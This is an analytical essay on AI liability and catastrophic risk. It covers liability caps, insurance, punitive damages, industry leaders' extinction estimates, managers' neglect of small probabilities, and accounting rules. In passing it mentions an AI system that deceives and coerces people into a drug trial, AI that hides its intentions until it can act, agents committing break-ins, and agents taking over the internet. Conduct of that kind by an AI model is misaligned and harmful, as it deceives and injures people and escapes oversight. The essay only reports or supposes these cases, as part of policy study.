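If an AI model killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so a developer's expected liability for extinction is zero, however high the risk. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, calls such harms "practically non-compensable" in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 interview. He includes disasters that would destroy the courts, and those that would bankrupt any company and exhaust any insurance policy. The government can't take on liability for extinction instead, because governments are also judgment-proof against it, as Trout's companion paper *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) points out.

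Weil illustrates the problem with a company that has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The expected profit is $50 billion. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected loss of life is $80 billion. Liability gives the company no reason to refuse the bet, even though the expected loss exceeds the expected profit.

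A cap does not reduce developers' liability for extinction, because they had none. It could still raise the risk of extinction indirectly, if it made developers less careful about smaller disasters with the same causes.

The people who run the company may not be cautious without legal pressure, even though a disaster would kill them too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals racing to release a very powerful AI, where a disaster would hurt both equally, whichever of them caused it. Each rival faces the same harm from a disaster whether it releases first or lets the other do so, so that harm doesn't affect its choice. In the model, making the disaster worse therefore does not delay release at all.

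Liability delays release in Tan's model because only the company that releases the AI has to pay. Suppose release costs $10 billion, the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and the winner takes the whole prize. Without liability, a rival releases once the prize is worth more than about $11 billion, no matter how bad a disaster would be. If it would owe $50 billion after a disaster, it waits until the prize is worth about $17 billion. Even liability far smaller than the damage makes the rivals wait for a larger prize. However, Tan warns that a company may accept a heavy penalty if coming second would mean losing everything.

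The model assumes a disaster is equally likely no matter which developer releases first. If each developer instead thinks it is more careful than its rivals, fear of a disaster gives it a reason to release sooner.

Because nobody could collect damages after extinction, Tan wants developers to hand over collateral before release and to lose it if they release without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows. This penalty would be stronger than Tan's formula implies, because the formula multiplies the penalty by the chance of disaster, while a developer that released without a certificate would be certain to lose its collateral. If the collateral were $50 billion, a developer without a certificate would wait to release until the prize was worth about $67 billion. A cap on damages would not weaken this penalty unless the legislature capped the collateral too.

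### Trout's case for a cap

Trout's 2024 proposal applies the nuclear liability model to AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for events that caused, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses, and nobody else would be liable for those events. The law would cap the developers' liability and require them to carry insurance.

Trout supports a cap partly because he thinks insurers would charge prohibitive prices for unlimited cover against such large and uncertain risks, and society would lose the benefits of the technology. He also argues that a cap need not weaken a company's incentives if lawmakers set it well above what the company could pay and require insurance up to that level. The insurance matters because, as he notes, the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger.

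If developers had to buy liability insurance, they would pay every year for a remote risk of disaster, even if their managers thought it would never happen. Shavell gives the example of parents who must buy more insurance before their teenager can drive, and who may decide to wait a while.

Trout's package could slow developers down or speed them up, depending on the details. In the invented example, strict liability might raise the victims' chance of winning from 50% to nearly 100%. With a $15 billion cap and premiums that tracked the risk, three months of testing would then save any developer about $30 million. Under the old rules, the same testing would have saved $5 million for a start-up worth $5 billion and $500 million for the company that could pay $500 billion. The package would therefore give the start-up more reason to wait and the larger company much less.

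Trout's own condition, a cap well above the company's means, would avoid this. But he later estimated that commercial insurance runs out at around $20 billion, which makes the condition very hard to meet for the richest developers. Google could pay far more than that, so the industry or the state would have to provide the rest of the cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests layers of private cover with the government paying for losses above them, and notes that the government could demand security measures or contributions in return. Unless those contributions rose with each developer's risk, though, the public money would compensate victims without giving any developer a reason to wait.

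Trout objects that caps far beyond $200 billion would "simply lower activity levels", because he thinks spending more on safety would do little to reduce such extreme risks. He offers no data for this view, and the $200 billion figure is only an illustration.

But lower activity is what is at issue when people worry about the pace of AI. Under strict liability with full insurance, a $200 billion cap would make the three-month delay worth $400 million to the developer in the example, and a $1 trillion cap would make it worth $2 billion. A delay that cost the developer between $400 million and $2 billion would therefore happen only under the higher cap. Trout counts lower activity as a drawback, but each of these delays could prevent more expected damage than it cost the developer.

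Not all of these delays would be good for society. Customers also lose when a useful model arrives late, and the developer's own costs don't include most of that loss. If the delay deprived users of benefits worth $1 billion, it would be worthwhile only if it cost the company less than another $1 billion. Trout is right that a very high cap could slow AI too much, but a fall in activity wouldn't by itself show that it had. That depends on how large these benefits are compared with the danger.

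His claim about care may even strengthen the case for a high cap. If developers can't make a model safer by spending more on it, their only remaining precaution may be to wait for better methods or not build the model yet. Care and delay are also hard to separate in practice, because a company that tests a model for three months doesn't release it during that time.

### Weil's punitive damages

Weil wants liability to cause delay. In the interview he says that if a developer thinks releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, he wants it to wait six months for better safety tools. Since nobody can collect damages for extinction, he would make developers pay for that risk in cases where the harm is smaller.

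Weil imagines a company that uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and a few hundred suffer. They could sue for their injuries under existing law. Weil would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victims' own losses, because the company could not have been sure that its system would fail in such a limited way. The jury would consider how much uninsurable risk the company took by using the system, and whether precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced that risk.

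In the invented example, the expected damage from releasing now is $5 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $1.25 billion, so punitive damages would have to supply the other $3.75 billion. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the model first causes a smaller accident of the same kind and the victims win in court. The punitive award in that case would have to be $15 billion, or $9 billion with three more months of testing. Waiting would then save the developer the full $2 billion that it is worth to society, a quarter of it through ordinary liability and the rest through punitive damages. A cap on damages for the catastrophe itself would not change that total, provided that it did not limit punitive damages and juries raised them to make up the difference.

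American courts would not make such an award today. They generally require malice or recklessness before they allow punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far these can exceed the victims' losses. An award of $15 billion for a few hundred injuries would probably be many times too large. Weil doubts that courts will change the malice or recklessness requirement on their own. State legislatures could change it, but the constitutional question would remain.

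The proposal also works only if smaller accidents are likely enough. If their chance were 0.5% instead of 25%, the award would have to be $750 billion, more than the developer could pay, and the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that punitive damages would not work for risks that are unlikely to produce a warning first. An AI that could hide its intentions until it was able to carry them out might be such a risk.

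A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them before any happen. But it might prevent only the ones that lead to lawsuits. In the interview, Weil worries that companies could learn to eliminate small failures while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. They would then expect few punitive awards and have little financial reason to delay.

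## Why do leaders who give high odds of catastrophe keep building?

A developer's expected liability depends partly on how likely its leaders think a disaster is. Some leaders and senior researchers have publicly given estimates, a few of them very high. But most of these estimates concern human extinction, after which nobody could sue, so they are weaker evidence about fear of liability than they might seem.

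Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, posted his estimate of the risk on X, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes it. Dario Amodei gave his at an Axios event, according to Windows Central. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports an estimate of up to 20% for Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, while Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026) reports 10% to 20%. Sam Altman has avoided numbers. In July he called the odds "very low" and refused to give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). In October he said the risk was not zero, according to 赵's *Altman深度访谈*, a Chinese summary of a *Vanity Fair* interview.

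| Who | When | Chance | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Not reported | 10% to 20% | "Doom", not defined further | Not reported |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2026 | "Very low" | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated |
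| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2026 | Not zero | AI ends human civilisation | Not stated |

Axios also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, but it gives no figure for Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

These figures aren't directly comparable. Hubinger's is for everyone dying within ten years. Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly," which could include outcomes that most people survive, and it has no deadline.

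News reports also disagree about what Hubinger said. Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026) reports a "low" chance of at most 10%, but Hubinger's post says more than 10%. Pringle seems to have combined two separate statements. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and gave the higher figure for the next decade.

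AI researchers as a group have been somewhat less worried. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them, and the median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. Between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question. AI has improved a great deal since then, so their answers might have changed.

Hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, yet Hubinger still works at Anthropic, which is still training more powerful models.

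### A resignation at Anthropic

Hubinger posted his estimate in reply to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there and said he was leaving the industry. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were gambling with people's lives.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thinks the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure they are under, not that it is fake. Researchers see the dangers but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thinks private companies should not decide alone whether to continue.

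Hubinger agreed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone. He said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling AI far more capable than humans, and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

Coxon and the two colleagues who replied mostly agree about the danger but disagree about whether a worried person should stay. Coxon thinks the companies are behaving irresponsibly, while Hubinger thinks his employer is doing what it can in a bad situation. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, even Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He was worried about the later effects of competition: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

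Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised Coxon for not saying what anyone should do about the danger. The complaint is fair, but Coxon's resignation is still useful evidence about what people inside the companies believe.

### If we stop, someone else will build it

Amodei gives the same reason that Coxon attributes to his former colleagues. In September he wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he argued that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

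If this is why leaders keep building, they should welcome limits that bind everyone, and several have said they do. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed within hours with Amodei's call for a slower pace. But a company that endorses a joint slowdown gives up little until somebody enforces it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the companies, "They can slow down any time they want to."

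The argument is also stronger for some companies than for others. A developer level with three rivals might barely delay the most advanced models by stopping, while one that is six months ahead could delay them by up to six months. Karpf describes Anthropic as currently winning the race, which makes it harder for Anthropic to say that its pace makes no difference. Coxon told Mills that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" inside the company about OpenAI and China, and that this can help justify pushing ahead.

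### A careful developer might lower the total risk

Amodei also makes a stronger claim, that Anthropic's presence makes the whole industry safer. He says the risk of disaster depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, so he rejects comparing AI development to a roll of dice with fixed odds. He argues that if a careful company succeeds commercially, others will copy it.

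Amodei gives an example from hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction would be 12% without Anthropic and is 10% with it. Hubinger could then believe, without contradiction, that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that working at Anthropic is one of the best things he can do about it. Whether he should stay depends on the two-percentage-point difference.

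Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. If its models pushed competitors to move faster, the chance without it might have been 8%, and the company would have made things worse. Amodei admits part of this problem when he says that being ahead gives a company more influence over others but also accelerates the field. He believes Anthropic's record supports its strategy, and says it has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

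Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That commitment would be important if outsiders could tell when the company had reached that point, but he attaches no probability to it. Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and this evidently hasn't led the company to stop.

### Benefits that might justify the danger

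Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer. His hopes for medicine are probably sincere, and they could make a large risk seem worth taking.

Rough arithmetic suggests that AI's potential benefits don't justify hurrying. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives. About 60 million people die each year, so even an AI that ended all death would need about 13 years to save that many. Delaying such an AI by one year would mean 60 million more deaths, equal to the expected loss from a 0.75% chance of extinction. On this measure, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The calculation leaves out poverty and illness, which strengthen the case for speed, and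 future generations, who strengthen the case for waiting.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, if developers used it for safety research, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". So although hope for AI's benefits explains why he builds it, it doesn't explain why he would build it quickly.

Altman uses the argument from benefits to justify some smaller harms from AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. In the *Vanity Fair* interview, he said that society would have to accept fairly serious cyberattacks from models that anyone can download, in exchange for the freedom those models bring. He pointed out that planes still crash despite strict government regulation, and said that politics, not technology companies, should decide how much risk is acceptable.

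Altman rejects the same trade when the risk is extinction. He told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, and called even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). But he also said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. He can keep building without contradicting himself because he has never agreed that the risk is that high.

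The harms Altman would accept are the ones victims could sue over. Accepting that such accidents will happen doesn't determine who should pay for them. People accept that planes sometimes crash but still expect airlines to compensate victims' families.

### Marketing, or loose talk?

The leaders may not believe the odds they give. Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department, because a product that could destroy the world sounds powerful. Other critics think the companies want regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. The warnings came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a possible valuation of $2 trillion.

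Coxon's resignation is evidence against the explanation that the warnings are meant to attract investors. He left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares, so he would not gain from a rise in its valuation, although he still holds shares in OpenAI. He also wrote that many executives speak more mildly to the press than in private. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of the safety situation, which is an odd decision for a company using warnings to attract investors. He concedes that some people use fear of AI as an excuse to concentrate power, but says this doesn't make the danger unreal.

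The warnings could also increase a developer's liability, because they make it harder to argue in court that a disaster was unforeseeable. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) satirizes this with an invented risk factor about letting employees post freely on social media. A company worried mainly about catastrophic liability would probably try to stop such posts. But Hubinger was giving a personal opinion, and Anthropic's lawyers may not have seen it first.

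The numbers are more likely sincere but imprecise. Axios writes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". Someone who uses the figure that way probably wouldn't multiply it by a sum of money to decide whether to release a model in March or June.

### Who stays, and who bears the loss

Another possible explanation is that the people who feared AI most have left or never joined, leaving the calmest to make the decisions, but the evidence is mixed. Coxon left, and Mills notes that researchers at other companies, particularly Google, have also resigned over safety. But Marks reports that senior staff are more worried than junior staff, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the most frightened people usually left. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board the day after Coxon resigned.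 He expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without better safeguards.

People may instead leave or stay according to what they think their work achieves. A researcher who is terrified of AI has a reason to join a frontier developer if she believes she can make AI safer, and a reason to stay away if she expects only to speed up its development. The companies would then employ many people who fear extinction but few who think development should stop.

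Leaders may also keep building because most of the harm would fall on other people. An AI executive would die in an extinction along with everyone else, but his would be only one of eight billion deaths. He could accept a gamble that might bring him wealth, fame or a cure for his own illness, even if it was terrible for the world. Money can't be the whole explanation in Altman's case, because he has no direct stake in OpenAI, although 赵 reports that Altman wishes he had taken one.

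This explanation fits survivable disasters better. If an AI-assisted virus killed four thousand people, the executives who released the model would probably not be among them. Liability could make them more careful about such a disaster, but it would do much less to change the mind of someone who keeps building because he thinks a worse company would take his place.

### The probability that matters for liability

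Extinction creates no liability, so a company's liability risk from catastrophe depends on the chance that its own model causes a large disaster that victims, courts and some of the company's money survive. A leader can think extinction is likely without thinking such a disaster is likely.

Two hypothetical chief executives each expect victims to have a 50% chance of winning in court, and their companies could each pay at most $500 billion. The first thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, but that her company's models have only a 0.5% chance of causing a survivable trillion-dollar disaster, because she expects dangerous AI to stay hidden until nobody can stop it. The second puts extinction at 1% and the survivable disaster at 5%. The first company's expected liability is $1.25 billion, a tenth of the second's $12.5 billion, even though its chief executive thinks extinction is 20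 times as likely.

Hubinger's figure also covers AI from every developer. If four companies were equally likely to cause a disaster, each would be responsible for only a quarter of the risk.

Beliefs about the future can weaken the fear of liability further. Musk has predicted that money won't matter in ten years because AI will make everything abundant, though Altman doubts this, according to TMZ. An executive who really believed it would have little reason to worry about damages due in 2036.

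None of the leaders in the table seems to have publicly estimated the chance of a large but survivable disaster. Amodei has come closest, by warning that AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave a date by which AI might be capable of this, but not how likely it is to happen. His 25% figure may include survivable disasters, but he did not say how much of it they account for.

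Amodei's belief that a year or two of extra safety work could greatly reduce the risk may be more relevant. Because of that belief, a cap on liability could affect Anthropic's pace more than that of most other developers, if he also considers what the company might owe.

Altman gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down, and liability was not one of them. He said OpenAI held back its Astra 6.1 model because it did not meet the company's safety standards. He also says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026).

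In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) said that following federal AI rules should not in itself protect a developer from claims under state law. That is notable for a company that could be sued, but it is a view about what the law should be and does not explain why Anthropic is cautious.

Bessent has claimed that the companies warn of a 10% chance of extinction and then ask the government for a "liability shield". He may have been referring to the antitrust exemption that Law360 reports the companies requested. Such an exemption would protect them from lawsuits over being too cautious but would not spare them from paying the victims of an accident, so his claim may not be evidence that they fear paying for a disaster.

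The leaders' silence about catastrophic damages is only modest evidence that they ignore such damages, since discussing them could upset investors and help future plaintiffs. But senior people at these companies have publicly said things that would look much worse to a jury, so legal caution alone probably doesn't explain why they discuss extinction so often and damages so little.

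## Do managers act on very small probabilities of very large losses?

A manager may treat a very small risk of disaster as zero, in which case a cap on liability won't change her decisions. Or she may fixate on how terrible the disaster would be and disregard how unlikely it is. Unlimited damages could then restrain her more than their expected value justifies, and a cap could speed her up more than a simple expected-value calculation predicts.

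Both errors can be called "probability neglect". In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the law professor Cass Sunstein uses the term mainly for fixation on a frightening outcome, but adds that people who neglect probability may also treat real risks as nonexistent. It is clearer to use the term only for fixation and to call the opposite error "ignoring small probabilities".

### Paying nothing or paying too much

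McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, with the chance of loss ranging from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%. At that probability the expected loss was 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid far more. Bids at 1% split in a similar way when the loss was $40, and 50 rounds of practice did not remove the split.

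*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes a similar experiment with large sums of money and very small probabilities. Again, many people would pay nothing for protection and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the odds vague, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. Nobody knows the precise odds of an AI disaster, so managers may be less inclined to ignore the risk than if they had an exact but tiny figure.

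People may have bid zero because they disregard any risk below some threshold. This would also fit the laboratory studies in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), where people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort, which may put people off buying insurance. This explanation makes more sense for a homeowner than for a frontier developer. The company in the earlier example expects to pay $1.25 billion in damages if it releases its model now, so it could easily afford $10 million for an estimate, but nobody can sell it a reliable one.

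If some developers worry about the risk and others ignore it, as these bidders did, a liability cap would speed up only the ones that worry. But in a close race, the developers that ignore the risk may already determine how fast the others move.

### A vivid disaster and an abstract debt

Sunstein describes an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people to imagine a study that might cost them $20 or give them a short, painful electric shock. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the figures were $7 and $10, so the probability made much less difference to what people would pay.

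Sunstein's own experiment gives weaker support. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. Making the risk ten times higher raised the average answer by 173% when he described the cancer plainly and by 81% when he described it in gruesome detail. The difference between those increases was not statistically significant.

An executive may picture an AI-assisted epidemic as vividly as people imagine a shock. But the company would owe money, and people's answers about money followed the odds much more closely than their answers about shocks. The executive may therefore fear the deaths and not the debt, in which case a congressional limit on damages would not reduce that fear.

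People can overreact to unlikely money losses too. Someone who pays $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 pays five times the expected loss. If a manager weighted damages the same way, her company's $1.25 billion of expected liability would feel like $6.25 billion. A $15 billion cap would reduce this perceived liability to about $190 million. The cap would then remove about $6.1 billion of deterrence, compared with $1.2 billion if she weighted the damages accurately. Nobody knows whether a result for $20 holds for billions, but it is plausible that managers overweight unlikely losses of that size too.

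A manager who can't tell a 0.5% risk from a 0.3% one might refuse to release the model, but she wouldn't pay for tests that lower the risk from 0.5% to 0.3%. Such managers may be common. In another study that Sunstein cites, people were willing to pay about the same insurance premium whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in 10 million. People will pay much more to eliminate a risk than to reduce it, but no test can guarantee that the risk is gone. Fear of unlimited damages might therefore stop some launches without making the others much safer.

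### What a clean record teaches

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students choices between two gambles. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for real money.

In one problem, the students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average. Only 36% of those who read the odds took it, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The typical student who learned by clicking clicked only 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare result less often than its true odds predict.

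Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that those students had seen too few rare results, not that they had undervalued the ones they knew about. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) responds to this objection by looking for underweighting that sampling error doesn't explain. The dispute matters little for AI developers, because none of them has yet paid for a disaster large enough to reach a cap.

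Suppose a company has released 20 models, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them has caused one is 90%. If the risk were 0.1% per model, that chance would be 98%. Twenty safe launches are therefore almost no evidence about whether the risk is 0.5% or 0.1%, but they may leave managers feeling that launches are safe.

Close calls can have the same effect. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. After a near miss, a developer's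 staff could therefore take more risks even if their estimate of the probability of failure stayed the same.

But a near miss can also frighten people. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. According to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, the same event can look "resilient" if people credit good precautions or "vulnerable" if they credit luck, but people find near misses reassuring much more often than alarming.

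OpenAI paused training after its agents' break-ins in July 2026, but those break-ins had victims. When a filter blocks a request for help with a virus, no one is harmed, and managers can easily take the block as proof that the filter works, even if a slightly different request would have got through.

### How managers use odds

Most of these experiments tested students or members of the public, but older research suggests that managers are often no better at this. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability, pay close attention to critical performance targets, and distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling.

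Managers who are insensitive to probability could either dismiss a remote disaster or obsess over it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anticipating risks averting the worst* (2008) gives some reason to expect them to dismiss it. It cites a study in which fewer than a quarter of managers asked how likely the outcomes of a risky decision were. When the researchers told another group the odds, fewer than 20% used them. The article also says that most executives avoid thinking about unlikely events until after they happen.

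Zur Shapira's book *Risk Taking*, based on a survey of 700 managers, describes a more cautious group. They too imagined scenarios instead of estimating probabilities, but the need to avoid particularly dangerous results strongly influenced them. If AI executives think this way, a lawyer could persuade them more easily by describing how one lawsuit might bankrupt the company than by presenting a 0.25% chance that it will.

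Managers' attention to targets probably matters more for the pace of AI, because they check progress toward launch dates and revenue goals every week but have no weekly target for avoiding disasters.

### Can a company correct its managers?

Large companies employ specialists to notice what busy executives overlook. Sunstein thinks experts are generally better than ordinary people at considering probability, and he expects markets to reduce neglect of probability because some buyers and sellers will notice differences that most people miss. But in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser argue that corporations and governments also overreact to dreadful but unlikely events, partly because they must respond to frightened individuals.

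A company could start by showing managers the total risk across many models instead of the risk from each one. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) discuss how more people may buy flood insurance when they see the total chance of a loss over a longer period. Similarly, a manager who ignores a 0.5% risk per model might act on the almost 10% risk that it adds up to over 20 models. Chaudhry and her colleagues note that whether the effect lasts was an open question.

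Leaders can also affect what their staff notice. Design World reports on a study of problems during uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. NASA recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when people saw the project as especially significant. AI developers easily persuade staff that their work is significant, but it is less certain whether their leaders put safety ahead of speed.

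Release decisions usually involve several people, who may have drawn different lessons from the same close call. Near-miss researchers writing for PreventionWeb say nobody has yet established whose view would dominate in such a group.

### How a catastrophe drops out of the accounts

Seeing a possible loss in the company's accounts could remind managers of it, but American accounting rules leave out most remote losses. The standard on loss contingencies, ASC 450-20, covers existing situations that may cost a company money, such as lawsuits and product defects. It sorts possible losses into three classes, which Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* explains.

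| Class | Meaning | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Likely | Record the loss if it can reasonably estimate the amount, and otherwise disclose it |
| Reasonably possible | More than remote but less than likely | Disclose the nature of the loss, with an estimate or a statement that it can't make one |
| Remote | A slight chance | Usually nothing, unless silence would make the accounts misleading |

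The standard gives no percentages, so companies must judge where each class begins. A 0.5% chance of disaster would almost certainly be remote.

A possible AI disaster can also be left out of a company's financial statements for other reasons. While a developer is still planning a model, any damages would belong to a future period, and the company can't record them in advance. After release, a hidden danger might count as an existing situation. But if no potential claimant seems aware of a claim, the company doesn't have to disclose it unless someone will probably bring the claim and has a reasonable chance of winning. The standard also doesn't require a company to disclose that it has too little insurance.

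Accounting rules classify a possible loss by its likelihood, regardless of its size. A company records a likely $10 million settlement in its accounts but not a 0.25% chance of owing $500 billion, even though the expected cost of the second is $1.25 billion. Companies record some other liabilities at fair value, which does take into account outcomes that are less than probable.

These rules can make a worthwhile delay look like a mistake. In the earlier example, three months of testing reduced the developer's expected liability by $500 million. If the delay cost $400 million in profit, the company would be $100 million better off on average. But its accounts would show only the lost profit, so a manager who watches performance targets would see a bad quarter.

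Critics have complained for decades about how little companies must disclose about possible losses. *FASB Statement No. 5*, a 1982 article named after the 1975 rule, argued that the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting standards, had overreacted by letting companies stay silent about being uninsured. The board later proposed that companies disclose even remote contingencies that could have a "severe impact", according to Mondaq's *FASB Proposes Changes to Loss Contingencies Disclosure Requirements*. Reed Smith (2012), a law firm, reports "overwhelming opposition" to the proposal because companies feared that disclosure would help their opponents in court. The board dropped the project in July 2012, according to Roth's *FASB Abandons Changes to Disclosure of Loss Contingencies* (2012). Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees* (2025)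 says the guidance has not changed significantly for decades.

Managers can learn about remote losses in other ways. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to discuss contingent liabilities that might affect their finances. A board's risk committee can ask about a disaster of any size, regardless of the accounting rules. Lenders have a particularly good reason to ask, because they gain little from a faster launch but could lose their money if damages bankrupted the company. An insurer's premium turns the remote loss into a yearly expense that appears in the accounts. But committee members and lenders can ignore small probabilities too.

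### Executives who talk about catastrophe

Unlike the managers in the older studies, AI executives discuss catastrophe constantly. Sunstein cites research showing that people worry more about an unlikely danger after discussing it, even when most of what they hear is reassuring. Some leaders also put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, well above the 1% at which McClelland's bidders split. These people are very unlikely to treat AI catastrophe in general as impossible.

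An executive who sincerely warns the public about an AI disaster could still ignore liability when approving a particular release. Suppose the executive thinks there is a 10% chance that some developer will cause a large but survivable disaster in the next ten years. If four developers each release five models a year and every model is equally dangerous, the risk per model is about one in 2,000. If the victims have a 50% chance of losing in court, the chance that a given release leaves its developer owing damages is about one in 4,000.

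Executives' experience of safe launches may also weaken the effect of these warnings. The warnings resemble the written odds in Hertwig's experiment, and each safe launch resembles a click that brings no loss. Executives get many of both, and the experiments don't show which would influence them more after several years.

This psychology therefore makes developers more likely to ignore catastrophic damages when deciding on a single release than when planning many models, where the combined risk is large enough to notice. A liability cap might then have little effect on when any one model launches but more effect on how many models a board chooses to release in a year, if someone shows the board the total risk.

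## Do short tenures and pay schedules hide distant liabilities from executives?

An executive who weighs small probabilities correctly may still ignore the risk of a catastrophe if other people will pay for it. In the earlier example, three months of testing reduced the company's expected liability by $500 million and cost it $400 million in profit. But a chief executive who owns 1% of the shares could make more money by skipping the tests.

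She releases the model early, and profit rises by $400 million. If investors see the profit but not the extra risk, the company's value rises by about the same amount and her stake by $4 million. Three years later she sells her shares and leaves. In the fifth year the model causes a disaster, the victims sue, and whoever owns the shares by then bears the loss.

She comes out ahead only if investors miss the risk. If they noticed it, they would value the company at $500 million less from the day of the launch, and she would lose $5 million to gain $4 million. Investors in AI companies certainly know about catastrophic risk in general. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warned them of "existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus. But they can't easily tell that a particular launch has a 0.5% chance of disaster and that three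 months of tests would have reduced it to 0.3%.

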